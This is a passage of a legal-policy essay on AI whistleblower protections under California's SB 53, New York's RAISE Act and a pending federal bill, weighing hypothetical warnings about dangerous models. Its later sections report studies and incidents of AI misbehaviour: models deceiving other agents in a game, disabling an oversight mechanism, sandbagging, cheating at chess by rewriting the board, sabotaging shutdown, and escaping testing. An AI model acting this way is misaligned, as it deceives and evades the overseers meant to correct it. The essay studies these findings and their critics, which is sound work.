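Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the clearest account of why the act is so narrow. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to consider the harm that insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly would rise sharply. He wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

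Leaks of secrets are a real concern, but SB 53 already limits them by protecting disclosures to officials and inside the company, not to the press or competitors. With recipients limited this way, excluding contractors and most staff prevents few additional leaks. The exclusion does reduce the number of weak reports that somebody has to read, and LawAI concedes that staff responsible for safety incidents are likely to send better-informed ones.

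Neither reason supports a threshold of 50 casualties in particular. An employee who reports a danger to 40 people reveals no more about the model than one who reports a danger to 60. The threshold makes more sense as a reflection of the act's subject, which is catastrophes. The act uses one definition for both the companies' duties and the employees' rights. This keeps the drafting simple, but a definition suited to deciding which risks a company must plan for also determines which employees it may dismiss for giving a warning.

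### From the first drafts to the final act

The 27 March draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the threshold for a "critical risk" at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final version, in September, lowered the casualty threshold to 50. An employee could easily conclude that the bill had become more generous.

In most other respects it became stricter. The March draft had no single-incident rule. It protected an employee who reasonably believed that the company's activities "pose a critical risk", and did not also require a specific and substantial danger. It covered any cyberattack, including one that a person directed. Its clause on crimes by AI systems covered any Penal Code violation that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding one, if the model acted with limited human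 intervention.

These differences could have changed the result for a larger version of warning D, in which a chatbot contributes to 110 suicides a year. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, so an employee could have argued under the March draft that the model was doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The company would have replied that a chatbot has no intent. Under the final act, an employee could not make this argument.

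The draft also covered more people. It protected every employee, corporate officers, and any contractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing or managing the risk. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. An amendment on 5 September also added the exclusion for lawful federal activity. In June, an expert panel appointed by Newsom had recommended that the law protect all employees, contractors and third parties.

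The added danger test may matter in court because judges usually assume that a legislature changes its wording for a reason. An employer could point out that the March draft protected reports of a critical risk without requiring a "specific and substantial danger". It could then argue that legislators added the phrase to exclude some warnings of catastrophic risk, most obviously warnings of improbable catastrophes. The employee would answer that legislators just copied a familiar phrase from other whistleblower laws. The drafts do not show which side is right.

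### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 1047 also had a threshold. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage through listed causes, or other grave harms of comparable severity. The San Francisco Public Press omits this threshold when it summarises the bill as covering any risk of serious harm.

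The vetoed bill's test for whistleblowers was nevertheless closer to severity weighting than SB 53's. An employee could report a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. American courts have long judged whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the probability and gravity of an injury against the burden of preventing it. Learned Hand, who wrote the formula in *Dennis*, gave the best-known version of this test in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A 0.5% chance of 10,000 deaths is unreasonable by that method if better filters would remove it cheaply. Warning A would therefore have had a stronger case under the vetoed bill than under SB 53, which replaced it.

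New York's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sets a minimum-harm threshold for companies' duties but leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general statute, which has no such threshold.

| Measure | Minimum harm | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Employees, contractors and advisers |
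| SB 53, draft of March 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Employees, officers, some contractors and advisers |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in a single incident | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None of its own; Labor Law 740 applies |
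| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | None | Current and former employees and contractors |

The San Francisco Public Press reports that during the lobbying over RAISE, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their text with language nearly identical to that of California's SB 53, and that the sponsors resisted and kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability. The danger a New York employee reports does not have to meet the casualty threshold for companies, whichever figure applies.

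### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House. The Senate bill covers every employer engaged in commerce, not only frontier developers, and protects contractors and former staff. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and does not limit the harm to listed causes.

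The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law in connection with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose to public safety, public health, or national security". Employees may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress or a suitable person inside the company.

Warning D fits this wording well. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the OnLabor blog, gives the similar example of an employee who reported, before it was publicly known, that some AI models encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. He thinks this would probably fall short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk but would certainly be a substantial and specific danger to public health under the federal bill. "Certainly" is too strong, since an employer could still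 dispute whether the models caused the episodes.

The federal bill would also cover serious dangers that SB 53 leaves out. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a company whose new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks once a user gets around its filters. The attacks would cost tens of millions of dollars and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, then releases the model. This danger falls outside SB 53 because the damage is too small and a human attacker directs the model. The federal bill would protect an employee who reported the known danger and the company's poor response to it.

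The wording helps warning A less. "May pose" seems to mean that an employee would not have to believe that AI does pose the danger, but the danger itself must still be substantial and specific, and courts have considered likelihood as part of that requirement. A judge could also read "may pose" as a loose reference to dangers of all kinds. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, expect that reports of "highly speculative future harms will probably not be protected". *Chambers* left open whether a 0.5% estimate based on test results is highly speculative, and the bill does not settle this.

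The bill sets a much lower bar for reports about theft. It separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The report doesn't have to involve a danger to the public or show that harm is likely. An engineer who learned that her company kept the weights of its best model on a poorly protected server could report it without estimating the risk. If she warned that the model might help to kill 10,000 people, she would have to show a substantial and specific danger. The bill gives no reason for this difference, but the theft provision shows that Congress can write a test based on possibility.

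### Failure to respond

Unlike the law for civil servants, the federal bill requires the employee to report both the danger and a failure to respond appropriately to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the second requirement. They argue that it could double the burden of proof, since the employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. They expect courts to need years to define an appropriate response, which nobody has yet done. In the meantime, an employer could point to any step it had taken, however cosmetic, and claim that the employee had no protection.

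The burden is probably lighter than they suggest. The bill protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, and a failure to respond is part of the definition of a violation. She would therefore need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which is easier to show than actual inadequacy.

Timing creates a more awkward problem. Suppose an employee discovers a danger on Monday morning, tells her manager that afternoon, and is dismissed on Tuesday. When she made her report, the company had not failed to respond, because it had had no time to. It can therefore say that she reported a danger but no violation. She might reply that the company should have found the problem earlier, or that dismissing her was itself a failure to respond, although that failure came after her report. The bill protects internal reports, but an employee's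 first internal report is the one most likely to come before any failure.

The requirement could occasionally help someone with a warning like A, because what counts as an appropriate response depends on what is at stake. A company that refuses to spend a few thousand dollars on a filter that would remove a one-in-200 chance of 10,000 deaths has not responded appropriately, even though the attack is unlikely. A court reading the bill this way would weigh probability and severity against the cost of precautions, as SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" would have required. It would do so only after accepting that the danger was substantial and specific.

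### The attempt at fast passage

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman in June 2025 to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly unless a senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how senators of both parties objected to several bills in their last week before the election campaign, including the Kids Online Safety Act. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

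The current Congress ends at the start of January 2027, and a bill that has not passed by then lapses. In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who was promoting his own AI bill, thought that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the November elections and probably also in the session that follows them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

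A separate House package could affect the state laws before Congress deals with Grassley's bill. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026 and then split it into eleven bills. The draft would suspend for three years state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving general consumer and civil rights statutes in place. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the safety provisions in November and a possible floor vote in December.

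If Congress passed that package without Grassley's bill, and courts held that it displaced all of SB 53, including its whistleblower sections, Californians at AI companies would again have only section 1102.5, which protects reports of violations. New Yorkers would probably lose less, because Labor Law 740 covers all employers and does not regulate AI development.

### State laws without a minimum

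Labor Law 740 protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since 2022, the law has covered such reports even when the employer has broken no rule, and it also protects former employees and many independent contractors. LawAI's reading may be too hopeful when only one person is in danger, because an employer can argue that a danger to a single customer is not a danger to the public.

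The New York statute also differs from *Chambers* on timing. An employee must normally try to alert her employer and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem before she goes to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious. If the danger is distant, the engineer in warning A must therefore normally go to her employer first, but she does not lose protection just because the danger is distant.

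Illinois has its own frontier law, SB 315, but workers there can also use the state's general Whistleblower Act. That act protects reports to a government agency about an activity that the employee believes in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The engineer in warning A would need only an honest belief that the danger was substantial and specific. In 2025, Colorado legislators considered HB25-1212, a bill for AI workers that set no minimum harm, but it did not become law.

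### Whether the federal case law comes with the phrase

Federal, New York and Illinois law and Grassley's bill all use the words "substantial and specific danger", and SB 53 reverses the adjectives. Judges often presume that a legislature that copies a phrase with an established legal meaning intends to keep that meaning. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to follow the Whistleblower Protection Act more closely because three decades of decisions have interpreted its wording, so employees and their lawyers can predict the outcome of a case.

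Those decisions include *Chambers*, which has a sentence denying protection to disclosures of dangers that depend on speculative or improbable conditions. The predictability helps an employee who warns of a flaw in a product that is already hurting people, but the engineer in warning A might do better with a new phrase that no court has interpreted.

No court would be bound to follow *Chambers* under any of these other laws. Under Grassley's bill, an employee would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take her case to a jury in federal district court if the Secretary had not decided it within 180 days. Appeals would go to regional courts of appeals, which may find a Federal Circuit ruling persuasive but can reject it. New York's courts have their own decisions on the phrase, which was in Labor Law 740 for decades before the 2022 change. Until then, the employee also had to show a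 violation of law.

Some of the federal reasoning also applies poorly to private companies. In *Standley*, the Federal Circuit relied partly on Congress having left the choice of satellite instruments to officials. Judges avoid second-guessing such choices because officials answer to elected politicians for them. An AI company does not answer to elected politicians in this way when it decides to release a model, so a court has less reason to dismiss an employee's objection as a policy dispute. The three factors for judging a danger do not depend on who the employer is, and they would be the easiest part of the federal reasoning for a judge without her own precedents to borrow.

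## Warnings about models that have not been trained yet

In warning B, an employee fears that a planned training run will produce a model that escapes control. She has no model to test, but she can list the steps between the plan and the disaster and guess how likely each one is. The numbers below are invented, and each is the probability of a step given that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Chance | What the employer will say |
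|---|---|---|
| The run goes ahead | 0.9 | Plans change |
| The model becomes able to escape | 0.3 | Nobody can know this in advance |
| The safeguards fail | 0.1 | Engineers are still building them |
| The escape kills 10,000 people | 0.1 | No escaped model has ever done this |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.27%. That is about half the annual figure in warning A and well above the break-even probability of 0.1% for 10,000 deaths when a false alarm costs $10 million. But the engineer in warning A has test results, while each number here could be challenged as speculative.

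The first objection, that the employer may cancel the run, is the weakest because cancellation is the outcome the employee wants. A court should judge the danger of a plan by assuming the company will carry it out, which raises the total to 0.3%.

The second is stronger, because by her own numbers the model probably will not be able to escape. A judge who follows *Chambers* could call that an improbable condition and end the analysis there. She also cannot base the third number, the safeguards' failure rate, on today's weaker models, because a model capable of escaping is also better at defeating safeguards. If the company has not designed its safeguards yet, 0.1 may be far too low.

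She has the least to say about the fourth. Nobody died in the break-in at Hugging Face, and experts disagree about how an escape would lead to mass death.

Small changes in the guesses can also change the total a lot. If each of the last three numbers were halved, the total would be about 0.03%, and if each were doubled, it would be about 2.2%. The break-even probability lies between these totals, so two sensible colleagues could disagree about whether her warning is worth protecting without disagreeing much about any single step.

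### The value of an early warning

A warning before training gives the company time to postpone the run or build better safeguards. After release, people are using the model and attackers may already have what they need. Suppose that warning before training raises the chance of averting the harm from 0.1 to 0.5. If each life is still valued at $10 million, the break-even probability falls from about 0.1% to about 0.02%, which is below even the pessimistic total of 0.03%.

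The employer's best reply is that she should wait. If training ends and tests show that the model can escape, the first two steps are settled and the probability rises to 1%. A warning then would be nearly four times as likely to be right as one made now.

On these numbers, warning early is still better than waiting. The early warning saves $135 million on average (0.0027 × 0.5 × $100 billion) and costs about $10 million if it is a false alarm, which it nearly always will be, so the net benefit is about $125 million. If she waits, there is only a 27% chance that she will have anything to report, and a report would then save $100 million on average. Waiting therefore saves an average of $27 million, less about $3 million for false alarms, or about $24 million. Waiting is even worse if the model might escape during training, before anyone has tested it.

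This result depends on the early warning having a 0.5 chance of averting harm. Officials who hear that a future model might be dangerous may not know what to ask the company to do. If the early warning also had only a one-in-ten chance of averting harm, it would save $27 million, the same as waiting, and cost more in false alarms. Early warnings therefore deserve protection mainly when somebody can act on them. For example, officials could act on an employee's warning that the company should not start the run until it has disconnected the training cluster from the internet.

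### "Pose", "may pose" and "development"

Most danger provisions were written with existing hazards in mind, and small differences in wording decide whether they reach a planned run.

SB 53 covers warnings that a developer's "activities pose" a specific and substantial danger, according to the text published by FindLaw. The present tense lets the employer argue that a plan endangers nobody until someone carries it out. The employee can answer that preparing the training run is itself an activity. The employee can also argue that a present danger can lead to a distant injury, as the First Circuit accepted in a case about mercury in the Penobscot River, although that mercury was already in the river.

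Other words in the act help her. The National Law Review reports that a catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. "Development" matters because a model that escapes during training has never been deployed. The definition also refers to what this work "will" contribute to, so it covers future harm.

The definition of a frontier model is harder to apply. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as a model that "was trained" with computing power above the act's threshold, and nobody has trained the model in warning B. Read literally, the past tense would exclude every model until its training was complete. But the act also covers companies that have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a model must be able to count as one once its training has begun. This argument does not clearly extend to models whose training has not started.

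The company must also be a frontier developer. A company that has already trained a model above the threshold qualifies, so SB 53 covers warnings about its runs in progress and probably about those it is planning. A new company does not qualify until its first such run starts, so its staff have no protection under the danger provision while the plan is still easy to change.

Reporting a violation of SB 53 instead would rarely help an employee who is worried about a model that does not exist yet. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and to some it uses internally. The employee would therefore struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its framework.

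The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has the most helpful wording. It refers to a danger that the "development, deployment, or use" of AI "may pose", and unlike SB 53, it has no definition that depends on finished training. An employee could fairly argue that planning a run is part of development and that "may" covers what the run could lead to.

The bill may still not protect warning B, for two reasons. The warning may be one of the speculative ones that Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to leave out. The whistleblower must also report that the company failed to respond appropriately, and before a training run starts, the company can always say that its response is scheduled. Deleting that requirement, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would help warning B more than most warnings, because a company has had the least time to fail when the danger is furthest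 away.

New York's statute, like SB 53, uses the present tense "poses", but it has no definition of a model that the warning must meet. British law expressly covers future dangers, but *Kraus* requires a better-than-even chance, and 0.27% is far below that. A legislature that wanted to protect warning B could remove the doubt about tense by covering activities that "pose, or if carried out as planned would pose," a danger.

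### Evidence before training

An employee cannot test a model that does not exist, but she can often see the evidence her company uses to forecast what its next models will do.

Warnings about models that have not been trained yet can draw on trends in earlier models' test scores. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In these hacking exercises, the solver breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. OpenAI then said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability", according to Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*.

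A trend like this is only weak evidence for a forecast. It has two data points, and at the same pace the score would have reached 100% within two months, after which the test could show no further progress. A prepared puzzle is also easier to break into than a well-defended bank. Still, an employee who relied on the trend would be using the same evidence as her employer.

Smaller models are better evidence of how an untrained model might behave. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to assess how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before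 proceeding. A company that uses small runs to decide whether a large one is safe can hardly argue that no reasonable employee would draw conclusions from them.

An employee can use the company's own risk thresholds to make a vague fear more specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. An employee who writes that the planned model will probably cross this line, and that the safeguards the policy requires will not be ready, has described a particular danger in terms her employer already uses. Crossing the line would support the second number in her chain, though it would not show that anyone will die.

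Her strongest evidence may be a defect that already exists. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models broke out of testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which republished a New York Times report. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees did not need to predict a future model's abilities in detail, because the weak security already existed, much like the inadequate cooling system in the Senate's example of a reactor.

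Their case also shows how the federal bill's second requirement could work. If an executive hears a warning about security and puts the schedule first, the employee has good evidence of a failure to respond, which she could take to a government agency. She would then have both parts of an "AI violation" before the next training run began.

### What OpenAI did before it had proof

Developers sometimes act on dangers they have not proved. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion, but gives no probability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted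 the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

As a further precaution, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

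Under OpenAI's rule, the company acts unless it can exclude the danger, whereas under *Chambers* a federal employee loses protection unless she can show that the danger is likely enough. Suppose an OpenAI employee had written to a government agency on 6 August that she could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. Under the reasoning the Merit Systems Protection Board used against Standley, her warning would have described nothing "more than a possibility", even though OpenAI used the same possibility to justify halting work the next day.

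The comparison is limited because Astra already existed, so its evaluators had a model to test. OpenAI was also responding to a recent disaster of its own, the Hugging Face break-in. The large run that OpenAI put on hold before it started is the closer parallel to warning B.

OpenAI then proposed making this kind of caution routine. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and conceded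 that an AI model would be hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process is meant to work. After a team writes its safety case, someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of security, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem later undermines the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

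The dissent is a version of warning B that the company has commissioned. An employer that asks one person to estimate the risk of a coming run would look inconsistent if it fired another for sending her own estimate to a supervisor, and a court could reasonably treat the practice as evidence that such estimates are a normal part of the work. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. If the run in warning B is pretraining, the earlier and usually larger stage in which a model learns to predict text, the company would not have to write a safety case for it. The guidelines are also voluntary, and skipping a safety case would probably break no law.

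By 18 November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also said that frontier training should have no live internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that at the start of December the company's leaders proposed that all developers prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce this. The same article reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

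An employee's lawyer can use all this to show that well-informed people treat unproven dangers as serious, which bears on whether the employee's belief was reasonable. It is less useful for showing that the danger was legally "substantial and specific", since a company may take precautions against risks far smaller than any a court would recognise. Courts should also be careful about treating a precaution as an admission. If companies lost retaliation cases because they had written "we cannot rule it out", their lawyers would advise them to stop writing it, and the public would hear less about models like Astra.

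### How often forecasts miss

The remaining objection is that forecasts of what a model will do are often wrong, in both directions. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. In the other direction, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed, during limited internal use, in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited use. Those evaluations had examined a finished model, and predictions made before training have even less evidence to draw on.

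Better measurement may not help soon. OpenAI proposes capability levels based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. An employee who extrapolated from them could be badly wrong about the next model through no fault of her own.

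A forecast about an untrained model can support a reasonable belief even though such forecasts are unreliable. An employer could argue otherwise, but the same argument would undermine the company's reassurances. If nobody can predict what the model will do, a confident claim that it will be harmless is as poorly founded as a confident claim that it will escape. The uncertainty is a reason to give a dangerous capability an intermediate probability, such as the 0.3 in warning B.

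An employee who warns about a model that has not been trained yet is limited in what she can reasonably say. The evidence could support her belief that the training run has perhaps a three-in-ten chance of producing a model that could get out, and that the company has no plan for that. If she went beyond the evidence and wrote that the run will produce a model that gets out, to get an official's attention, her case would be easier to dismiss. A judge could also ask how her method would have done on earlier models. If the same trend line had predicted the abilities of the last three, that would be a better reason to credit her forecast than her seniority. If it had missed all three, she would need other evidence.

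## Warnings that rest on disputed evidence of misalignment

In warning C, an employee's tests suggest that a model behaves well only when it appears to be observed, but equally qualified colleagues attribute the results to the way she built the test. If the company dismisses her for reporting the danger, its lawyers will say she took one side in a scientific dispute. A judge with no training in machine learning will then have to decide whether that affects her legal protection.

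### Debatable decisions and debatable dangers

Civil servants can report gross mismanagement as well as dangers, but a claim of gross mismanagement fails if reasonable people could disagree about the alleged error. The Federal Circuit set this rule in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), a later ruling in the dispute over John White's criticism of the Air Force's standards for colleges. It held that an employee who criticizes a lawful policy must reveal an error so serious that it is "not debatable among reasonable people".

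White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 took part in the programme, and some of the 13 objected only to parts of it. His own lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and he lost. The Air Force had scrapped the programme by 1996, but the court considered only what he could have known when he spoke up in May 1992.

The rule has limits. The court rejected the government's argument that criticism of a lawful policy can never qualify, and it did not require unanimity, since "Not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person." It also noted that the rule does not apply to reports of lawbreaking. An employee can reasonably believe that her employer broke the law even if lawyers would disagree.

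If the rule applied to dangers, it would defeat warning C, because her colleagues are reasonable people who disagree with her. The Merit Systems Protection Board applied it to Teresa Chambers's warnings about police staffing, but in 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the Board had "improperly blended" two separate standards. Every police budget decision trades some safety for money, and the judges did not think Congress meant to treat every resulting danger as a mere policy issue. In 2010 the same court added that a safety statement does not lose protection because it involves a policy disagreement. The court still uses the stricter rule for gross mismanagement, as it did in 2017 in *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board*.

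The disagreement in Chambers's case was over how much to spend on police, whereas in warning C it is over whether a danger exists. The 2008 ruling does not directly address the second kind, but the reasonable-belief test does. An employee loses under *White* if a reasonable person could side with her employer, but the reasonable-belief test requires her to show only that a reasonable person could side with her. Reasonable people can take either side of the same dispute, so she should not lose protection merely because qualified people disagree.

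Under the Federal Circuit's 1999 ruling in White, colleagues' agreement with an employee is not enough to establish that her warning is protected, so their disagreement should not be enough to rule out protection.

Because likelihood is one of the *Chambers* factors, the company can still make a good argument that a danger half the experts do not believe in is speculative. The court has not explained whose estimate of likelihood counts when estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

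To be protected under the pending federal AI bill, the employee must report a failure to respond appropriately as well as a danger. Choosing a response is a management decision, so a court might apply the *White* rule and hold that doing nothing was at least debatable. The bill's "reasonably believes" wording weighs against that approach.

### What the experiments have found

Whether her belief is reasonable depends partly on what other researchers have found. They call an AI system "scheming" if it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

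A recent example is *Four Bridges* (2026), which put current models into a game with several AI agents. Only one agent had information about a deadly room, and the researchers classified what it did with that information. The share of runs in which it deceived others ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 more often kept silent or endorsed a plan that sent another agent there. The margins of error are consistent with about fifty runs per model, so the true rate for GPT-5.6 Terra could be anywhere from 2% to 17%, but the gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

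The gap between models helps an employee whose colleagues call her results an artefact, because if the game alone produced the deception, every model should have behaved in much the same way. But the experiment cannot show that any of these models would deceive its developers. Bluffing is normal in many games, and the human writing used to train models contains a great deal of it. The harm in the game was not closely related to the deception either. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all runs, and the rate was about the same for most kinds of honest behaviour.

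An earlier experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, came closer to the fear in warning C. The researchers gave each model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then found information that its developers wanted something different, and a way to disable an oversight mechanism. Some models sometimes disabled it.

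### What the critics say

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Excitement lasted until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, think some researchers on scheming are prompting their models in a similar way.

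Critics of research on AI misalignment object to its heavy reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that attributes human motives to models. In one study of "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The critics point out that the model may simply have been following instructions, as models tend to do.

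Critics also object to the design of Apollo's test. A model told to pursue one goal at all costs, and then shown a conflicting one, may waver between the two. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert and then reads that another is better. If the model wavered just as often, they argue, wavering alone would not be evidence of a threat to humanity.

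The critics do accept some of the findings. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and they think this warrants the claim that it often cheats. They object to the study counting unexpected moves as hacks, because an unexpected move may just be a bad one. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

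The size of a reported effect can depend on choices that readers hardly notice. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of model outputs repeatedly, changing which AI model judged them and whether borderline scores counted. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two members of the same safety team could therefore agree about every transcript and still report rates that differ more than threefold. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also discuss a claim that models sabotage efforts to shut them down. Later investigators traced much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

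They would require less support for a claim about what a model did than for a claim about why it did it. The employee in warning C can use this distinction when she writes her report. She can write "The model broke the rule in 3 of 200 runs that mentioned monitoring and in 41 of 200 that did not", which anyone with access to the model can check. If she writes "The model is hiding its real aims from us", she is making a claim about the cause, which her colleagues can dispute even if every number is right.

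*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best summary of the field as a whole. It rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole of the ability in question, and would hold outside the laboratory. It called strategic deception "weakly plausible", and more assessments supported that rating than any other. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reaches a similar view, accepting many criticisms of the experiments but still concluding that they point to concerning behaviour.

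One of the ratings weakens warning C. A model that behaves well only under observation must be able to tell observation from ordinary use, which is part of what researchers call situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", partly because the methodologically strongest study found evidence against it. Her colleagues could fairly cite this rating against her warning. She could answer that the studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and that more generous scoring would have changed the rating to "weakly plausible".

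No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think responsible research may be unable to achieve this for the most dangerous abilities, because the most realistic test of whether a model would escape is to give it the chance. They advise regulators not to apply the same standard of evidence to risks that differ this much in structure. Courts should be equally careful, because protecting only employees with proof from real use would require an experiment that nobody should run.

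### What the summer of 2026 added

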